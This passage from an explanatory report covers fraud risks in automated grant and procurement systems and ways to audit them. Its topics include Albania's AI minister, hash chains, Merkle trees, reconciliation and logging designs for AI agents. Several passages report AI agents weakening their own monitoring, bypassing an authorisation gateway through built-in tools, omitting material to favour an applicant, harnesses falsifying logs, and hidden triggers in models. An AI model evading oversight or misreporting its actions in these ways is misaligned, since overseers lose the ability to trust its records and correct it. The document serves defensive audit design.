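Automation could nevertheless reduce the total loss, because far fewer people are in a position to steal. A rough estimate of the expected loss is

L = N × q × s

where N is the number of people with the necessary access, q is the chance that one of them uses it corruptly in a given year, and s is the number of grants that such a person diverts. With 200 clerks, a 5 per cent chance and 50 grants each, the expected loss is 500 grants a year. If five people can change the settings, each has a 1 per cent chance of doing so corruptly, and each could divert 10,000 grants, the expected loss is also 500.

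If the clerks act independently, about ten will be corrupt in a typical year, and their agency will usually lose between 200 and 800 grants. The automated agency will lose nothing to its editors in 95 per cent of years and at least 10,000 grants, or 10 million euros, in the others. It has a 78 per cent chance of going five years without an incident, so its managers can infer little about the risk from a clean record over that time.

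All of these inputs are invented, and the result depends heavily on them, but the calculation suggests a limit to what the Indian experiments can show. A study that compares many areas over a year or two can measure frequent, small thefts well. It would probably miss a rare compromise of the central system, which could affect areas both with and without the reform. The measured reduction in leakage is real, but it doesn't account for whatever risk the states took on by centralising payments.

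### Claims that are correct in form but false

Malcolm Sparrow, a former British detective chief inspector who teaches at Harvard, has argued since the 1990s that the biggest danger is false claims entering a system that works exactly as intended. Sparrow (1996), in *Automation Fosters Health Care Fraud*, considered hackers who manipulate payments comparatively rare.

His argument concerns US health insurance, where doctors, hospitals and suppliers bill an insurer for each service. The software checks that the treatment fits the diagnosis, that the price is within limits and that the policy covers the patient. It doesn't check whether the patient was ill or the treatment took place. A fraudster therefore only has to find a combination of diagnosis, procedure and price that the software accepts. If the software rejects a claim, it sends back an explanation that helps the fraudster correct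 the next one. Because the software treats similar claims the same way, which protects honest claimants from arbitrary treatment, a fraudster who gets one claim through can expect thousands like it to go through as well.

Sparrow adds that automation removes the clerk's common sense, because software stops an absurd claim only if a programmer foresaw that kind of absurdity. In one case Sparrow cites, a medical centre billed New York's Medicaid programme for nearly 400,000 imaginary visits between 1980 and 1987. The centre's computers generated both the claims and the supporting medical charts.

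Falsified medical records defeat a common type of audit. Sparrow (2008), in *Fraud in the U.S. Health-Care System*, describes how insurers selected some paid claims for review and asked the provider to mail in the medical record. Providers typically had 90 days to reply, and the reviewers accepted the record as true. A fraudster could pass by falsifying both the claim and the record, as long as the two matched. The audits behind the official Medicare overpayment estimates had the same weakness.

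In *An e-ripoff of the U.S.* (2011), Sparrow applied the argument to public payments in general. He summed up the fraudster's rule as "bill your lies correctly" and gave examples from the US economic stimulus. A tax credit for first-time home buyers paid $9 million to 1,300 prisoners, 241 of whom were serving life sentences. Sixty-seven people claimed the credit for the same house. In a random sample of people who received another credit for saving energy at home, 30 per cent did not appear to own a home.

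An agency could have stopped most of the payments in these examples by comparing the claims with a list of prisoners, a property register, or its other claims. Many agencies now make such comparisons before they pay. The invented agency takes the applicant's income from the tax register instead of asking her to state it, so she can't lie about it on the form. For impossible or duplicate claims, Sparrow's description of a system that pays on trust no longer fits an agency that matches its data well.

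A false claim can still fit the records if no register contains the fact that matters. This happens with the US Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-paid workers through the tax system. In 1994 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) sent criminal investigators to verify a random sample of claims. According to Sparrow, 38.8 per cent were inflated or entirely unmerited, and 26.1 per cent of the money went to the wrong people. The Protecting Americans from Tax Hikes Act of 2015 required employers to report wages earlier and the IRS to hold these refunds until mid-February, so that it had time to compare claims with reported wages. The IRS still estimated that about 27 per cent of the credit paid in fiscal year 2024 was improper.

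Those two figures come from different methods and include honest mistakes, so they can't show whether fraud went up or down. Matching wages would not solve the problem, because the credit also depends on self-employment income and on whether a child lived with the claimant for more than half the year. Self-employed people have no employer to report their income, so that information comes largely from the claimant. No register reliably records where the child lived.

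Matching also adds little if the same person controls both sources, as when the medical centre wrote its own charts. Similarly, a company can report wages for employees who don't exist so that accomplices can claim benefits in their names. Checking details against a register also gives no protection against somebody who has stolen a real person's identity, since everything except the bank account will match.

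Sparrow's argument still holds, but more narrowly. When a system matches claims against independent records, a fraudster must either lie about something those records don't cover or corrupt the records too. Matching makes false claims harder but gives fraudsters more reason to bribe the people who maintain the records.

Sparrow's point about predictability is harder to judge. He wanted fraud controls to have an element of mystery, so that nobody could learn them by trial and error. A laboratory experiment suggests that mystery can have a drawback when a machine does the checking. In *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025), participants privately saw a random number and reported it for money, with higher numbers earning more. Either a person or a machine then verified the reports, and those who had lied risked a substantial penalty.

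When participants knew how the verification worked, the size of their lies did not differ significantly between human and machine checkers. When the process was unclear, they exaggerated more if a machine was checking. Fewer people told small lies, and behaviour split between complete honesty and claiming the maximum.

But the participants played only once, so they couldn't test the checker with a few trial claims, as the fraudsters Sparrow describes do. Ordinary applicants probably resemble the participants more, while organised fraudsters probably resemble Sparrow's. An agency might deal with both by explaining how it verifies claims while keeping secret which ones it will check, though the experiment did not test that combination.

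Sparrow ranked the threats by comparing false claims with break-ins by hackers, using the evidence available in 1996. He had no figures on insiders who quietly change a setting, so an agency can't conclude from his argument that such changes are rare.

### Albania's AI minister

Public procurement, in which a government buys goods and services from companies, gives officials more discretion than a grant with an income limit. They decide what to buy, which companies may bid and how to score the offers. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would become a minister responsible for procurement, and he promised tenders completely free of corruption.

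Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people use e-Albania, the state's online portal. According to El País (Uruguay)'s *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, the National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) developed and runs Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. The virtual minister has no ministry, staff or budget of its own, and the government never named anyone legally responsible for Diella's decisions. The opposition Democratic Party has taken the question of responsibility to the Constitutional Court.

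El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* (2026) reports that Rama said the government was not delegating final decisions to Diella, which would process data and give quick answers. By that description, Diella would be decision support, although the announcement sounded like a plan for fully automated decisions.

Three months later, in December 2025, anti-corruption authorities carried out an operation against eight people, including the director general of AKSHI (the agency behind Diella) and her deputy, according to Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025). Prosecutors accuse the two officials of rigging tenders in favour of a criminal group. They also allege kickbacks, some in cash hidden in wine boxes. Authorities have ordered the seizure of more than 40 million euros in assets linked to the alleged scheme.

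No court has convicted any of them. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which summarises an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, stated in August 2026 that prosecutors had brought charges but no indictments. In early November the former director was still under investigation. Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK* reports that the Supreme Court had lifted her house arrest, that she must instead report to the police twice a month, and that she may not leave the country.

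The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development, and in September 2026 El País (Uruguay) reported no sign that anyone had used the platform to commit irregularities.

Diella does not appear to handle tenders yet. In September 2026 the head of the procurement agency said the project was still in development and its technical specifications had only just been written. *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, a notice from the government's Media and Information Agency, gave autumn of the following year as the target. But the economy minister said in October that the use of AI in procurement would begin that same autumn, according to Koha Jonë's *Ibrahimaj* (2026).

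On 17 November 2026 the government presented a new model of centralised procurement, and Rama announced that a second AI system, Gjoni, would soon join Diella. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* describes AI that would analyse risks and prepare documents, while Diella would keep a virtual file on each business so that companies no longer had to collect papers for every bid. Work on the new system was only beginning. 24 Ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports a video message in which Diella described its current work as about 20,000 interactions a day with e-Albania users and procurement as a new task.

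Prosecutors suspect that the two AKSHI officials favoured certain companies through unlawfully set tender criteria, according to Albeu's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj, paraqitet në SPAK për dosjen e tenderave*. Software that scored the bids perfectly would not prevent this kind of favouritism. If a criterion fits only one company, software that applies it correctly will choose that company every time, and the contract will look more legitimate because no official picked the winner.

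Prosecutors also suspect the group was behind the kidnapping of a technology entrepreneur in 2025. His abductors allegedly threatened to kill him unless he withdrew appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. A losing bidder who appeals serves as an audit point outside the agency and has a financial reason to look for unfair criteria. If the allegation is true, the group considered his appeals dangerous enough to use violence.

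Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes Rama as saying that losing bidders will be able to check the new process by hand, page by page. That would preserve this audit point, provided the pages show how officials chose the criteria and who last changed the settings, and bidders can appeal without fear.

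## Decision records that show alteration and omission

An auditor of a fully automated decision depends on the stored record because there is no clerk to ask. The record has to contain enough information for someone who wasn't involved to reconstruct the decision. The auditor also needs a way to tell whether anyone has changed the record or left something out of it.

### What a record must contain

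The table shows what the invented agency would need to store for one grant.

| Item | Example | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and their source | Income of 18,400 euros, fetched from the tax register on 3 March at 09:14 | Ask the tax office whether it supplied that figure |
| Version of the rule or model | Eligibility program 7.2, with a fingerprint of its code | Find out whether the authorised version was running |
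| Settings | Income limit of 25,000 euros, ranking weights | Compare them with the regulation |
| Output | Eligible, ranking score 61, granted | Repeat the calculation |
| Overrides | Who changed what, from which value, and why | Question that person |
| Payment reference | Bank reference, amount and account | Find the payment at the bank |
| Time of each step | Decision at 09:15, payment file at 18:00 | Look for steps in the wrong order |
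| What the system passed over | The cutoff, the applicants just below it, documents it retrieved but did not use | Look for people it should have ranked higher |

The software should write each entry as the step happens. If it compiles the record at the end, it may copy values that somebody has since changed. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) repeats this advice and a similar list of fields from compliance guidance. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) reduces the contents to five questions: who acted, under what authority, on what, under which policy and with what outcome.

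Both lists describe the action a system took, so they help less if the manipulation lies in what the system never considered. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) compares AI systems that retrieve and rank documents with the eunuchs who carried reports to the emperor in Tang China. The eunuchs gained power by choosing which reports arrived first, and did not always need to falsify any. Similarly, an AI agent could favour an applicant by never opening the letter that mentions a second income, and a log of its actions would look normal.

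Researchers disagree about how much of an agent's reasoning to store. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to log reasoning, including plans the agent rejected and the influence of the information it retrieved. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) record the proposed action and the sources the agent used, but deliberately leave out its reasoning because it varies between models and some providers may forbid customers to log it. The sources are probably more useful than the reasoning for detecting diversion, because an auditor can compare a list of documents with the case file, whereas a compromised agent's stated reasons may be false.

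A log's format also affects how easily a reader can find the relevant entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a failure in an artificial log and searched for the safety check that should have stopped it. A text search returned 79 matches, only one of which was relevant. When the log had a separate field for such checks, the search returned only the relevant entry.

### How a hash chain reveals an edit

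A *cryptographic hash function* turns any amount of data into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 produces a hash of 256 bits, or 64 hexadecimal characters. The same data always give the same hash, and changing a single digit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two sets of data with the same hash.

If the agency stored a separate hash for each record, an insider could change the record and replace its hash. A *hash chain* makes this harder by including the previous hash in each new one:

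h_i = H(h_(i−1), record_i)

Here H is the hash function, record_i is the i-th record and h_(i−1) is the hash of all the records before it. The table shows a chain of three records, with invented hashes shortened to four characters. An insider later changes the second record from a refusal to a grant.

| Record | Contents | Original hash | Recomputed hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Case 1001, granted | 8c1e | 8c1e |
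| 2 | Case 1002, refused (changed to granted) | 52fa | e907 |
| 3 | Case 1003, granted | b3d0 | 16ac |

The contents of record 3 are unchanged, but its hash depends on the hash of record 2. If the insider changes record 2 but not the stored hashes, anyone who recomputes the chain will find a mismatch.

The insider can get around this by replacing the stored hashes of records 2 and 3 as well. The chain is then consistent again, but it ends in 16ac instead of b3d0. Only someone who received b3d0 before the edit, and keeps it where the insider can't reach it, can prove that the log has changed.

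A hash chain is weakest at its end, because deleting the last record leaves a shorter chain that still looks valid. When Bindschaedler and colleagues edited and deleted records at ten positions in a log of 10,000, a simple hash chain detected the change at nine positions but not at the last.

*NovaFabric* (2026) traces linked hashes to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents, and credits Schneier and Kelsey with a way to protect the entries a computer wrote before an intruder took it over. The method cannot protect later entries, because an intruder who controls the computer can write false records and the chain will preserve them.

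### Merkle trees and a copy outside

To check a hash chain, an auditor must go through the records one after another, which is slow if they only want to check one case. A *Merkle tree* solves this by combining hashes in pairs. The agency hashes every record, then hashes the resulting hashes together in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash remains. This hash, the *root*, depends on every record.

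To prove that one record is in the tree, the agency supplies the record and an *inclusion proof*, which consists of the neighbouring hash at each level. The auditor combines them step by step and checks that the result equals the root. Each level halves the number of hashes, so a tree of a million records has about 20 levels and the proof needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) reports proofs of 448 bytes, or 14 hashes, for a log of 10,000 entries.

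An applicant could use such a proof to check that the log contains the decision stated in her letter, without seeing anyone else's case. A related *consistency proof* shows that today's log contains yesterday's log unchanged, with new entries only at the end.

All these checks work only if the agency can't replace the root. The agency could send a root to the national audit office every evening, and a year of daily roots would take less than 12 kilobytes. The insider could still rewrite entries made since the last root went out, so sending roots more often leaves less time for tampering. Two outside recipients who compare their roots can also catch an agency that shows one version of its log to the auditor and another to a court.

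Bindschaedler and colleagues deposit the roots on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain. They estimated that making a deposit after every 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself.

A blockchain is useful mainly when the parties to a dispute have not agreed on anyone to trust. If they already trust someone, a time-stamping service or a public log run by a third party may be cheaper. An agency that already answers to a national audit office probably doesn't need a blockchain.

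### A valid log can still be incomplete

Hashes and outside copies protect the integrity of the entries that the agency wrote. They do not show that every payment has an entry.

Suppose the invented agency claims that every grant it paid followed an authorised decision and offers a signed, chained log as evidence. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that a log supplied by the audited party cannot establish such a claim by itself. The proof uses two possible histories that leave the same records.

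In one history, the agency pays 598,800 grants and logs a proper decision for each. In the other, it pays the same grants plus 1,200 to accomplices, and logs nothing for the extra ones. The log, the hashes, the signatures and the roots at the audit office are identical in both histories, so any method that examines only these records must give the same answer both times. Confirming the claim would be wrong in the second history, and rejecting it would be wrong in the first. The method can avoid error in both only by reporting that these records are not enough to determine whether the claim is true.

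Neither stronger cryptography nor depositing the root hash outside the agency would reveal omitted payments, because the agency computes the hash only from the entries it chose to write.

The claim that every payment had an authorised decision is easier to refute than to confirm. One payment without such a decision refutes it, provided that somebody independent kept a complete record of the decisions. To confirm it, the auditor needs an outside record in which any unauthorised payment would have appeared.

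Zhao illustrates the problem with an invented firm whose AI agent emails documents. The agent's log is signed and chained, passes every check, and lists three emails. The firm's mail gateway, which another team runs, shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth email by an unlogged route, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have used the same account. The auditor can use the discrepancy to decide where to look, but needs more evidence to find out who sent the email.

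The financial auditing standard ISA 315 distinguishes completeness, meaning that every event that should have been recorded was recorded, from occurrence, meaning that the recorded events happened. To test completeness, auditors start with documents from outside the organisation and look for the matching entries in its books.

The proof assumes that the outside record is accurate and that the audited party may omit entries but does not invent them, whereas a real insider may do both.

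### An experiment with 28 false logs

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that write software, testing logs with omissions and logs with invented content. Each agent consists of a language model and a *harness*, the program that passes messages between the model and its tools and writes the log.

In one experiment, researchers added a hash chain to the log of the aider harness and then made the harness record false entries. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had not produced. The harness's own chain passed the check in all 28 runs because the harness had computed it from the false entries.

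The researchers also kept a second log, which the harness could not alter. It copied everything that passed between the harness and the model, and recorded which programs ran and which files changed. They compared the two logs to find replies missing from the harness's log, which were omissions, and sentences that appeared only there, which were inventions. The comparison revealed all 28 falsehoods.

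This was the easiest of their tests, because they knew what was false and used only one harness. In a harder test, they fixed the rules of comparison before the runs and used a model from a different company. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for invented entries raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs.

Some omissions were unplanned. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, left some of the model's tool calls out of its logs in 19 of 28 runs, although the logs looked complete and orderly. For example, if the model sent several calls at once, the harness rejected them and logged neither the calls nor the rejection.

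Reading the log more carefully would not have been enough. When Dai and colleagues altered one place in each of 115 logs, one AI reader flagged 49 per cent of the altered logs and 5 per cent of the intact ones. Another flagged 85 per cent of the altered logs, but also 42 per cent of the intact ones. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37 per cent of the altered logs and 10 per cent of the intact ones.

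The position of the second log matters. In another test, the harness changed a failed software test to a passed one before the result reached either the model or the log, so the copy of the model's messages contained the same false result. The record of which programs ran still showed the failure in all 11 runs where there was one to hide. A grant agency that copied its own internal messages could have the same problem, because a false income figure would appear in both copies. The agency would do better to keep independent records where data come in and where money goes out.

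These agents worked for at most seven minutes per task, and none handled payments. But the experiment supports Zhao's argument in practice, and the unplanned gaps in SWE-agent's logs suggest that logs are often incomplete even without a dishonest insider.

### Counting applications and payments

Every grant at the invented agency has to pass through the application form and the bank. Independent counts at these two points can test whether the log between them is complete.

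Suppose households submit 800,000 applications a year through a state portal run by another authority. The portal gives each application the next number in an unbroken series before passing it to the agency. The agency must log exactly one decision, a grant or a refusal, for every number. The bank supplies its own list of payments, and someone outside the agency compares the portal's applications, the agency's decisions and the bank's payments, a process called *reconciliation*.

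The portal has to assign the numbers. If the agency's software assigned them, it could discard an application and give its number to the next applicant without leaving a gap in the series.

The table shows how different manipulations would appear.

| What happens | Applications at the portal | Decisions in the log | Grants in the log | Payments at the bank | Result of reconciliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
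| No manipulation | 800,000 | 800,000 | 600,000 | 600,000 | Everything matches |
| Someone adds 1,200 payments to the payment file | 800,000 | 800,000 | 598,800 | 600,000 | 1,200 payments have no decision |
| Someone replaces 1,200 account numbers in the payment file | 800,000 | 800,000 | 600,000 | 600,000 | The totals match, but 1,200 accounts differ |
| Someone adds 1,200 invented grants to both the log and the payment file | 800,000 | 801,200 | 600,000 | 600,000 | 1,200 decisions have no application |
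| Someone discards 1,200 applications before a decision | 800,000 | 798,800 | 600,000 | 600,000 | 1,200 applications have no decision |
| Accomplices submit 1,200 applications with false data | 800,000 | 800,000 | 600,000 | 600,000 | Everything matches |

The comparison has to match each payment with a decision by reference, amount and account, because an insider who swaps account numbers leaves every total unchanged. It should also run in both directions, because an application without a decision can be a sign of fraud. At the port in Madagascar, for instance, someone withheld import declarations from the normal assignment.

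Reconciliation can't detect a false statement or a corrupt setting. If an editor raises the ranking scores of one municipality, each favoured household still has an application, a decision and a payment. The comparison shows that the agency paid what its system decided, but the decision may be wrong.

The lists will rarely match exactly, because banks return payments to closed accounts and agencies correct mistakes and pay again. An office that writes off three or four unexplained payments a day could write off the entire diversion. Every difference needs its own explanation, such as a returned payment with a bank reference.

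The outside list must also cover every route by which money can leave the agency. If the agency has an account at a second bank, reconciling against the first bank's list will miss payments from that account. The finance ministry should supply the list of accounts, since the agency might leave one out.

### Logging designs for AI agents

Deciding where to place the independent record is harder with an AI agent than with a fixed-rule system, because the agent chooses its own steps and may contact many services. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that AI agents had weakened their own monitoring, which is a good reason to keep logs where the agents can't access them.

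Recent designs use similar hashes and signatures but differ in which program writes the log. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' Agent Flight Recorder, a program beside the agent intercepts its actions. Agent Flight Recorder explicitly does not aim for a complete log, because an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no entry. Zhang's PunkGo puts the log inside a trusted core program on the user's computer. Agents can't alter the log, but an administrator with full access to the computer can rebuild it.

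A gateway can log everything an agent does if the agent has no other way to act. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) describes a gateway that checks every tool call against a signed authorisation and logs the outcome. The tools accept connections only from the gateway, so every call should leave an entry as long as that restriction holds. The system is still being built, and Racioppi reports no measurements.

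*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) shows how a gateway can be bypassed when the restriction is missing. The gateway runs on a separate machine, but in tests with two agent systems, the agents still had their own built-in tools, and the model used them to carry out the sensitive action without consulting the gateway.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* describes its records as complete by construction. Zhao's argument implies that an outside auditor can't accept this claim based on the records alone.

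*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) shifts record-keeping from the agent's side to the service that receives the agent's request. The service signs a receipt with its own key, encrypts it for the agent's owner and publishes it in a public log. This would suit a grant agency well. If the tax register signed the income figure it supplied, an insider who later changed that figure in the agency's database could not produce a matching receipt.

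The receipts can also be incomplete. A log operator could return ten receipts when there are twenty, and each of the ten would pass every check. Figuera suggests three remedies: the log operator can sign a statement that the list is complete, the owner can download the whole log, or services can send their receipts to several independent logs. A larger obstacle is that no service issued these receipts when Figuera wrote, and services have little reason to start.

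If a system confirms that it has logged a decision before the entry is safely on disk, a crash can erase the record of a decision that has already taken effect. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, measured how much waiting for the disk slows a system. A typical request took 0.14 milliseconds without the wait and 16 milliseconds with it, and the system could log only about 240 requests a second when it waited.

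That would be slow for a payment network, but the invented agency could log a year's 800,000 decisions at that rate in under an hour. Beshane's system, RuntimeGuard-AI V2, also numbers its records consecutively and stops if it can't write a record. Both features make accidental omissions easier to notice.

The table compares the designs. Their developers used different hardware and tasks, so the costs show only rough orders of magnitude.

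| Design | Who writes the record | What it protects | Measured cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Flight Recorder (Bindschaedler and colleagues) | A recorder beside the agent | Logged entries against edits, deletions and reordering | 0.05 ms and 512 bytes per event | Actions that bypass the recorder |
| RuntimeGuard-AI V2 (Beshane) | The program that checks each request | Confirmed entries against loss in a crash | 16 ms per request | Omissions before the system seals a batch of records |
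| PunkGo (Zhang) | A trusted core program on the user's computer | The log against the agents it records | Under 1.3 ms per action | An administrator who rebuilds the log |
| Mandato (Racioppi) | A gateway between the agent and its tools | A record of every call, if no other route exists | None reported | An operator who suppresses entries before an outside time stamp |
| aiAuthZ (Kodathala) | A gateway on a separate machine | The log against a compromised agent | Up to 0.03 ms per decision | Tools outside the gateway, and a full rewrite if nobody outside holds the latest hash |
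| Sello (Figuera) | The service that receives the request | Receipts against forgery by the agent or its operator | 0.45 ms and 467 bytes per receipt | Services that issue no receipts, and logs that withhold some |
| Outside ledger (Dai and colleagues) | A logger between the harness, the model and the computer | Against omissions and inventions in the harness's log | Storage of at least 1.08 times the log's size | An operator who rewrites the ledger |

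The costs are small for an agency that decides a few thousand cases a day. Finding an independent party to keep the second record is harder. The company that supplies the model could, for example, keep the record of model traffic. Dai and colleagues retrieved OpenAI's stored copies of all 708 model calls from one set of runs, and the copies matched the outside ledger exactly. For grants, the bank already keeps such a record.

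*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* also asks whether a log stays complete and fast under real load. An agency might lose entries only on the day before an application deadline, when an insider could most easily blame a technical fault.

### Keeping personal data private

Grant records contain incomes, addresses and family details, which the agency can't publish. It can instead publish a hash of each record, called a *commitment*. The hash doesn't directly reveal anything in the record, but the agency can't later produce a different record that matches it.

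Beshane points out that a plain hash offers little protection if there are only a few possible values. If the hidden value is an income between 0 and 100,000 euros, an outsider can hash all 100,001 whole-euro amounts in a moment and see which one matches. The usual remedy is to add a long random number to each value before hashing and keep that number secret until an audit.

The agency also needs a way to show an auditor some cases without revealing the rest. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each record with its own key, so an auditor who investigates three cases receives three keys. However, the keys for a batch all derive from one batch key, so anyone who obtains that key can read the whole batch.

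Privacy law may require the agency to delete personal data from a log that is meant to be unchangeable. In Kodathala's design, the agency clears the encrypted contents but keeps the entry and its hash, so the chain remains intact. The auditor can then see that a record existed but not what it contained. An insider might use such a deletion to hide evidence, so the agency should keep the contents until the period for audits and appeals has passed, and log who ordered the deletion.

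### Signatures that become forgeable

A *digital signature* lets anyone check that the holder of a secret key approved a particular record. Agencies may need their records for decades, and a signature scheme that is secure today may not stay secure that long. Once someone can forge the signatures, they can create a new approval and backdate it by ten years.

In November 2026, AI agents at Google DeepMind found a more efficient way to forge signatures made with 1024-bit keys in RSA, a long-established signature and encryption scheme. According to *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026), the attack works despite the fixed data that the scheme adds as protection, if the forger controls about half or more of the block of data being signed. The method improves on the best earlier attack by a factor of 1,600 and needs less than a thousandth of the computing power required to break the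 key itself.

Keys of 2048 bits or more are unaffected, and 1024-bit keys are already officially obsolete, so the finding matters mostly for old archives and systems that nobody has updated.

Choosing a newer scheme does not remove the problem. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes an attack that halved the effective key size of HAWK, a candidate for a new US signature standard. In November 2026, Anthropic also said it had less long-term confidence in two existing standards meant to withstand quantum computers because of a new algorithm. The algorithm poses no practical threat to current systems, according to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*.

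A few days later, Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256, a widely used elliptic-curve standard, according to thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. Beshane and Figuera both sign with Ed25519, which also relies on elliptic curves. An agency that adopts such a design should therefore make sure it can replace the signature scheme later.

To preserve old evidence, the agency can hash its records together with their signatures and have an outside party time-stamp the result with a newer scheme before the old one becomes weak. The roots that the audit office already holds provide similar protection. The attack on RSA does not affect SHA-256, so someone who forged a signature on a backdated grant approval still could not produce an inclusion proof that matched the root for that day.

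## Re-running decisions and proving which rule was applied

A record that nobody has altered can still contain the output of an altered rule. If an editor changes the rule to add ten points to the ranking score of every applicant in one municipality, the invented agency's software will log the inflated scores accurately, and every hash will match. To detect this, an auditor has to find out which rule produced the scores and whether it was the authorised one.

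The table lists five ways to do so, starting with the one that requires the most trust in the agency.

| Check | What the auditor needs | What it can show | Whom the auditor must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the rule | The rule in readable form, and someone who knows the field | The rule has no condition that the regulation doesn't support | The agency, to run the rule it handed over |
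| Re-running stored cases | The authorised program, its settings and the stored inputs | The logged results follow from that program | Whoever supplied the program and the inputs |
| Advance commitment | A hash of the rule, deposited before the first application | Nobody has replaced the rule since | Whoever holds the hash |
| Hardware attestation | A signed report from the processor | The computer loaded the approved software, which produced this output | The chip manufacturer |
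| Zero-knowledge proof | A commitment to the rule, and a proof for each decision | The committed rule gives this output for this input | The cryptography and the program that checks the proof |

### Reading 113 rules instead of 21,574 decisions

When a program applies a fixed rule, a reviewer can compare each condition in the code with the regulation and should notice a bonus for one municipality. A learned model usually has no conditions to read, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed that testing its outputs may not reveal a hidden trigger.

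Developers can instead choose a type of model that produces readable rules. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) uses such a model to recommend when coordinators placing deceased donors' kidneys in the United States should depart from the normal waiting list. Nearly 30 per cent of the kidneys that surgeons recovered in 2023 never reached a patient, largely because they were hard to place through the list. Departing from it can save a kidney, but is unfair to the patients who are passed over.

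The software estimates the probability p that a patient will accept the kidney within the first 100 offers. The researchers treated keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the queue as twice as bad as leaving the queue unnecessarily, so staying has an expected loss of 1 − p and leaving has an expected loss of 0.5p. The two are equal at p = 2/3, and the software recommends leaving the queue when p is below that.

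Two models make predictions using rules based on donor characteristics, such as age and blood values. A rule is used only if the 99 per cent confidence interval for its acceptance rate lies entirely above or below two thirds. In a test on 21,574 kidneys, these rules settled 93.5 per cent of cases, leaving the rest for individual review. Overall accuracy was 80.2 per cent, compared with 81.5 per cent for a more complex model without readable rules.

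The researchers then had an AI agent based on GPT-6 compare the 113 rules behind these recommendations with 20 research papers and guidance documents that the agent had picked. It accepted 62 rules, referred 43 to physicians and suggested reversing eight, all of which sent kidneys out of the queue. Six of the eight did so because of signs of acute kidney injury, although recent studies suggest that such kidneys can work well in selected patients. If the agent was right throughout, the software could still settle 81 per cent of all the kidneys.

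There was one rule for roughly every 190 kidneys, so a specialist could realistically read every rule. But the review was exploratory. The agent chose its own literature and criteria, gave individual reasons for only some of the rules, and sorted the others in groups. Clinical validation is still to come.

The agent was looking for outdated medical practice, and favouritism may be harder to spot. Two of the 11 rules that Pollack and colleagues describe in detail apply only if the donor's state is not recorded as California. This condition could reflect a real difference between hospitals or an accident of the data. The reasons given for flagging the two rules concern creatinine (a blood value) and missing biopsy findings, not the donor's state. A condition that favoured one municipality in a grant model could look just as harmless, so a reviewer should ask for an explanation of every such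 condition.

### Running the cases again

A reviewer who approves the rules still doesn't know whether the agency applies them. The auditor can check by running the stored inputs through a separate copy of the authorised program and comparing the results with the log. With a fixed rule, this takes little effort and the results should match exactly. In the municipality example, every favoured applicant would have a logged score ten points above the recomputed one.

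If the auditor re-runs the decisions with the agency's current program, that program will include the ten points and the results will match the originals. The auditor instead needs the version and settings that the responsible official approved, and should run them on a computer the agency doesn't control. To check a ranking, the auditor also needs the full list of applicants, because whether a household falls below the cutoff depends on everyone else's score. Re-running the approved program will repeat any error in it, but a second program, written by another team directly from the regulation, can reveal such errors.

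AI agents are harder to re-run because they choose their own steps. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes separating the agent's work from the decision. The agent can plan as it likes, but it cannot carry out a high-risk action itself. It has to collect signed statements from independent sources and submit them to a hub, which applies a fixed policy and refuses the action by default.

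For a grant, the tax register could sign the income figure, the population register the list of household members, and the bank the name of the account holder. Each signature would also cover a case number and an expiry time, so nobody could reuse a statement for another applicant. An auditor could later check the signatures and apply the policy again, regardless of how the agent collected the statements.

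Salfeld-Nebgen built a prototype but reports no measurements, and warns that the overhead may be disproportionate for routine decisions. At the invented agency, three statements for each of 800,000 applications would mean about five requests a minute, which is a light load for a computer. Persuading three other organisations to sign their data would probably be harder.

### Why language models give different answers

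If a language model makes the decision itself, re-running the decision may give a different answer even if nobody has changed anything. One reason is that models often choose at random among the likely next *tokens* (words or parts of words). Two runs make the same random choices only if they start from the same *seed*, the number the computer uses to generate those choices.

The other reason is rounding. Models usually calculate with floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can affect the result. On a machine that keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101.

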